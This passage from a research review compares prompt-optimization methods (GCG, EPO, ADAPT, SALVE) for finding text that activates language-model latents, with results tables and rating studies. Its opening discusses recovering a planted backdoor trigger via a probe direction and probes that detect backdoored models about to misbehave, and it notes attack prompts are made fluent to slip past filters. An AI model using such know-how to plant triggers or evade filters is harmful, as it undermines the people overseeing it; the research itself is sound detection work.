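They then trained a probe to detect the trigger in the model's activations, using examples of prompts with and without it. They changed EPO's target to maximizing the activations' projection onto the probe's direction. The new prompts were much closer to the real trigger and produced wrong answers in nearly 100% of cases.

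This doesn't solve the problem of finding an unknown trigger, because someone who has labelled examples of a trigger already knows what it is. But it shows that EPO could write suitable text when guided by a direction inside the model. Raising the scores of wrong answers gave it too little guidance, and no fluency penalty could have supplied the missing information, so the choice of target quantity mattered more than fluency here.

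It may be possible to find a useful direction without examples of the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes probes that recognized when models with planted triggers were about to misbehave. Some of these probes learned from generic pairs of contrasting texts that did not contain the trigger, and they scored above 99% on a measure where guessing gives 50%. A direction that works for detection may still be a poor target for prompt search, because the search could find unrelated text that also activates it.

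Saini, Tang and Liu (2026) provide further evidence that the target matters. In *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, they used EPO to find short texts that make models less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to agree with whatever opinion the user states. Their target was a direction computed from labelled examples of sycophantic and ordinary answers. The table shows how often each model chose the sycophantic answer, where 50% is neutral.

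| Target of the search | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added text | 72.5% | 86.0% | 82.0% |
| Random direction | 74.1% | 84.6% | 81.5% |
| The model's answers | 55.8% | 73.5% | 58.7% |
| Sycophancy direction | 49.9% | 50.6% | 62.7% |

Optimizing toward a random direction achieved almost nothing, so fluent text that merely moves the activations is not enough. Targeting the sycophancy direction also worked better than targeting the answers themselves on Llama and Qwen, though not on Gemma. This second comparison is less conclusive because the figures in the third row are identical to those that Saini and colleagues report for GCG, so the search method and the fluency term may have differed as well as the target.

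The most effective texts were mostly unreadable, and optimizing for an internal target did not prevent shortcuts. Some texts contained the letter "B", which helped because the sycophantic answer was often labelled "(A)". One readable text, for Llama, was "Confederate Telegraph, its editor and publisher", from which a reader learns nothing about sycophancy.

A good target isn't always enough either. Hu and colleagues instructed a model to love a particular animal and had it write sequences of numbers. They then searched for an instruction that would make those numbers as likely as possible. They prove that, under certain conditions, the original instruction is the best possible solution, which makes this a very good target. Yet none of 20 GCG runs produced a prompt that named the animal. Adding a fluency penalty lowered the cross-entropy from 11.70 to 4.38, but the prompts still never named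 it.

The paper's own method, SALVE, named the animal in 18 of 20 runs with the same target. It first optimizes a list of embeddings that don't have to correspond to real tokens. It then prompts the model to put them into words and keeps the sentences that make the numbers most likely. SALVE's prompts are as fluent as handwritten ones, but fluency alone can't explain its success, since a search in which GPT-5.4-mini wrote readable instructions never named the animal either.

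## ADAPT: a test of whether fluency makes results easier to interpret

Graham and colleagues asked people how natural optimized sentences sounded, but not whether the sentences helped them understand a latent. Cardoso and colleagues tested this in February 2026, in the paper that introduced the search method ADAPT.

Researchers developing attacks wanted fluent prompts partly because filters catch gibberish. Nobody filters the prompts used to study a latent, which leaves two possible reasons to use a fluency penalty. It might help the search reach higher activations by keeping it from getting stuck among garbled strings, or it might make the results easier to understand.

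### How ADAPT works

ADAPT extends GCG. An attacker can use one successful prompt many times, which may justify hours of computing, but every latent needs its own search, so Cardoso and colleagues wanted a quick method. It goes as follows:

1. Start from thousands of single tokens and extend them with tokens that the model itself finds likely, either at the end or in the middle. Run this search in three separate groups.
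2. Keep the ten best prompts, and remember which group each came from.
3. In each round, change one token per candidate. Half of the rounds, on average, use GCG's gradient to propose replacements, and the others use the model's own predictions.
4. Reserve two places for each group's best prompts. Give the remaining places to the candidates that improved most on their group's previous best.
5. After 25 rounds, return the prompt with the highest activation.

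The separate groups stop small variations of one prompt from taking over the search. Insertions in the middle matter because Cardoso and colleagues measure a latent's activation at the prompt's last token. If a latent fires only on "foo", a search that can only add tokens at the end will tend to produce "foo foo foo" instead of finding better words to put before a single "foo".

The fluency penalty grows during the search. Its weight in round *t* is

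*λₜ = λₘₐₓ / (1 + exp(−s(t − tₘᵢd)))*

where *λₘₐₓ* is the maximum weight (3 in these experiments), *tₘᵢd* is the round in which the weight rises fastest, and *s* sets the steepness of the rise. The early rounds are therefore almost free of the penalty. The user can also set a cross-entropy below which a prompt pays nothing.

The language model influences ADAPT's text through the starting prompts, about half the rounds of swaps, and the penalty.

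### Results on 486 latents

Cardoso and colleagues compared four methods on 81 latents from each of six layers of Gemma 2 2B. They chose latents that varied in how often they fire, how many different tokens activate them, and how concentrated their activation is on single tokens. Most prompts had ten tokens. The table shows how often the first method in each pair reached a higher activation than the second, regardless of fluency. Beam search here builds a prompt from likely tokens without gradients, as in the first step of ADAPT.

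| Pair of methods | Share of latents on which the first did better |
|---|---|
| ADAPT against beam search | 84.0% |
| ADAPT against EPO | 78.6% |
| ADAPT against GCG | 70.4% |
| GCG against EPO | 63.2% |
| GCG against beam search | 56.4% |
| Beam search against EPO | 50.2% |

Among the older methods, GCG did best in the early layers and beam search was slightly ahead in the last ones. The two tended to fail on different latents, which helps explain why combining them did well. ADAPT performed more evenly across the layers and failed on few latents where GCG succeeded.

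Each search took only about 80 seconds on one graphics card. Even if each of GCG's six prompts had its own 32 candidates per round, GCG tested only 9,600 texts per latent, compared with 256,000 in a run with Zou and colleagues' settings. A good starting prompt probably matters most when there is little time to improve a bad one, so ADAPT's lead might shrink in longer runs.

### Why EPO and GCG swap places

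GCG beat EPO on 63.2% of latents in ADAPT, whereas EPO beat GCG on 92.4% in ContextBench. Both studies used latents from Gemma 2 2B but scored the methods differently.

Graham and colleagues' fluency limits allowed 754 of EPO's 838 prompts but only 124 of GCG's 306. Cardoso and colleagues counted every prompt, so producing gibberish did not count against GCG.

They also took GCG's best result from six independently optimized prompts, which is a considerable advantage because GCG's results vary so much from run to run. EPO kept six prompts too, but these competed with each other and soon became variations of one prompt, so its result is closer to that of a single attempt. EPO's six fluency weights ranged from 0.1 to 15, so part of its search went into fluent prompts with low activations.

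The filter doesn't explain the whole reversal, since EPO also led in ContextBench without the filter. The choice of layers may have contributed, because GCG was strongest in the early layers and ContextBench includes no Gemma latents below layer 15. Cardoso and colleagues also measured the activation at the last token, while the ContextBench result uses the highest activation on any token.

De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, compare GCG and EPO more evenly. They gave the two methods almost the same number of candidates, about 76,500 for each target, and started each from one random string of 32 tokens. The targets were 64 activations that the open model Qwen3.6-27B produced on web text. Both methods searched for text whose activations pointed in the same direction as the target, measured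 by cosine similarity.

GCG's similarity score was 0.034 higher than EPO's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.001 to 0.067. But a model's activations share a large common component, which inflates these scores. After De Schamphelaere and colleagues subtracted the average activation, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.39 for GCG and 0.40 for EPO. EPO's prompts had an average cross-entropy of 4.91 and GCG's had 13.22, which is about the same as random tokens.

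So with equal numbers of candidates, EPO greatly improved fluency with little or no loss in the target quantity. But it took 3.4 times as long as GCG, mostly because of the extra cross-entropy calculations. Which method ranks higher therefore depends on whether researchers hold the number of candidates, the computing time or the fluency of the results equal. These rankings don't measure how well people understand each method's prompts.

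### A penalty did not help the search

To test whether fluency helps a search reach higher activations, Cardoso and colleagues added a constant penalty to GCG, with weights of 0.3, 1, 3 and 9. They used 50 latents, most of them difficult for GCG, from the last three of the six layers. Heavier penalties lowered the activations across the whole set.

Some loss is unsurprising, but the penalty was also meant to steer GCG away from dead ends and so more than make up for the loss. It evidently did not, at least when applied from the first round. Cardoso and colleagues point out that this doesn't test ADAPT's own penalty, which has little effect until later.

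A fluency penalty may also help little when the search starts far from readable text. In *BayesPrompt*, Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026) searched for questions that would make the small model Llama-3.2-1B give a particular answer. With "Roger Federer" as the target answer and random tokens as the starting point, GCG with a fluency term returned "pua Federawre yakkenpreuddel". When they instead started from a question written by a second model, which they had trained to generate questions from answers, it returned "who won the world's defeating singles player in tennis?"

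Across 371 question-answer pairs, the new starting point made penalized GCG's prompts much more fluent, close to the level of real questions. But these prompts made the target answers less likely than the real questions did. The objective was the same for both starting points, so the fluency term could preserve readable text but seldom produced it from random tokens.

Nando Tezoh and colleagues also developed a sampling method, and a language model judge preferred the sampler's question on 329 of the 371 pairs. But the sampler started from the second model's questions, while the methods it was compared with started from random tokens. When penalized GCG started from the same questions as the sampler, it came fairly close on both fluency and the probability of the answer. This supports starting from likely text, as ADAPT does, although the target here was an answer rather than a latent.

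### What three raters thought of the prompts

Cardoso and colleagues also tested how well the prompts help people understand a latent. They compared plain GCG, GCG with a penalty of weight 1, and ADAPT on the same 50 latents, plus 10 for which a search had exceeded the highest activation in the dataset. Three people, one of whom co-wrote the paper, rated one prompt from each method for every latent.

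The raters first saw an explanation of the latent, written by the authors, and the dataset examples that activate it most. The three prompts came in random order, without the names of the methods. Each also showed the model's three most likely next tokens, because some latents mainly prepare the model to write a particular word. The scale was:

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | No discernible pattern |
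| 2 | Roughly the right subject, but otherwise uninterpretable |
| 3 | A pattern that makes sense given the explanation and examples, but not from the prompt alone |
| 4 | A clear pattern that differs from the examples, for instance in language |
| 5 | An obvious pattern that matches the examples |

The raters' agreement was 0.65 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. That is reasonable for such a subjective task, but the raters still disagreed a good deal about individual prompts.

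Adding the penalty to GCG did not significantly change the ratings. It seemed to make very high and very low ratings slightly less common, without raising ratings overall. ADAPT's prompts received clearly higher ratings than the others.

Activation predicted the ratings much better than whether the search used a fluency penalty. For plain GCG, ratings had a correlation of 0.645 with activation relative to the dataset's maximum. Prompts whose activation exceeded that maximum were overwhelmingly interpretable, even though the search did not favour readable text. Below the maximum, the relationship was less clear. These ratings are good evidence that a prompt doesn't have to be fluent to show a person what a latent detects.

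But the correlation is across different latents, so it doesn't show that raising the activation of one latent would make its prompt clearer. A latent that fires on a single distinctive word may be easy both to activate and to recognize. The ten extra latents also added cases with very high activations to a set of mostly difficult ones, and such extreme cases tend to strengthen a correlation.

### How far the null result goes

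The result for the penalty covers only one weight, because the raters saw no prompts made with others. A given weight has less effect on the search when activations are larger. Suppose a latent can reach an activation of 100. At a weight of 1, lowering the cross-entropy from 13 to 5 adds only 8 to the objective, so a garbled prompt still scores better if its activation is more than 8 higher. Activations in Gemma 2 2B are typically much larger in the later layers, where the 50 main latents came from, so a weight of 1 may have done little to make their prompts readable.

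De Schamphelaere and colleagues used weights of 0.1 to 0.37 for EPO. Even at 0.1, a difference of 8 in cross-entropy changes the score by 0.8, which is large compared with a cosine similarity that cannot exceed 1. A better rating experiment would choose penalties by the fluency they achieve and include some prompts that are actually readable.

It would also compare prompts with similar activations. A fluency penalty lowers activation, and prompts with lower activations got lower ratings. The drop in activation could therefore offset a small benefit from fluency.

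The explanations affect how to interpret the ratings. A rater who knows that a latent detects magnets can look for magnets in the text, but a researcher studying an unfamiliar latent has to work out what to look for. Fluency might matter more to the researcher, because grammar can show how the words relate. In the human studies on image models, participants had to predict a unit's response to new images without being told what it detects, which is a harder test of understanding.

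The scale also rates some useful discoveries lower. A prompt that shows a pattern in another language or field can get at most a 4 because it differs from the dataset examples. For ContextBench's latent for famous people, a prompt about historical figures would probably have been rated lower, although it would have been more informative.

### Why ADAPT's prompts were clearer

ADAPT's higher ratings do not show that its fluency penalty works. ADAPT also differs from GCG in its starting text, how it swaps tokens, its use of separate groups and the number of prompts it keeps. Any of these differences could have produced higher activations, and higher activations alone would probably have improved the ratings.

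The ratings also don't show that fluency is irrelevant. ADAPT's starting prompts and swaps both introduce likely text, so it could produce more natural phrases than GCG even with the penalty switched off. To separate these effects, researchers could remove one part at a time, running ADAPT without the penalty, then with random starting prompts, then with gradient swaps only, and have people rate the results again.

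ADAPT's published examples are not very readable. They come from searches for prompts that activate two latents at once, which is harder than activating one. For the latents that respond to Marvel films and to magnets, the prompt ends "Stark magnet first unveiled as the", where Stark is the surname of a Marvel hero. Another prompt contains "magnetism currently ( determinediuminium". A reader can recognize the subjects of both, but neither is ordinary prose.

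Such a combination would be hard to find in a corpus, and it shows that two words side by side can activate both latents. This didn't work for every pair of latents. If each latent fires only on its own specific words, there may be no single last token that activates both.

### Evidence from later in 2026

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a direct reply to ADAPT or repeated its rating experiment. But De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested whether fluent text that strongly activates a latent leads to a good description of it.

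They trained a copy of Qwen3.6-27B to take a direction as input and write text that activates it, instead of searching separately for each target. The copy first learned from examples, then from a reward equal to the cosine similarity between the direction and the original model's activations on the text. The reward had no fluency term, only a small penalty for length. The text was still about as fluent as ordinary web text, presumably because the copy started out as a language model.

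These texts also matched their targets far better than optimized gibberish did. On the 64 activations used for GCG and EPO, single texts had an average similarity of 0.75 to their targets after subtracting the average activation. GCG's unreadable strings were therefore far from the best possible matches, and they may be strange partly because the search was unsuccessful.

This comparison favours readable text, however, because each target came from a real passage, so a fluent and perfect solution was certain to exist. A latent's direction may not have one. The best of eight texts exceeded the highest activation in a corpus of 10 million tokens for only 31% of 512 latents.

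De Schamphelaere and colleagues then had another language model describe each latent, either from the trained writer's texts or from corpus passages. A judge used the description to predict which new passages would activate the latent. The judge identified 38% of the activating passages using descriptions based on the writer's texts, compared with 71% using descriptions based on the corpus. The descriptions based on the writer's texts made the judge better at rejecting passages that did not activate the latent, so they were specific but too narrow.

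The new passages came from a corpus too, which gave corpus examples an advantage like the one natural photographs had in the image studies. The experiment didn't include descriptions based on gibberish, so it cannot show whether readable prompts are better than unreadable ones. But it shows that a fluent text can activate a latent strongly while leaving out much of what the latent responds to.

De Schamphelaere and colleagues suspect that the written texts were too similar. By one measure, eight of them amounted to 2.2 distinct texts, compared with 2.9 for eight corpus passages. Choosing more varied texts from those the writer had produced did not close the gap. ADAPT's separate groups are meant to produce varied examples of the same latent, but the raters saw only one ADAPT prompt per latent, so their ratings cannot show whether several prompts would represent it more completely.
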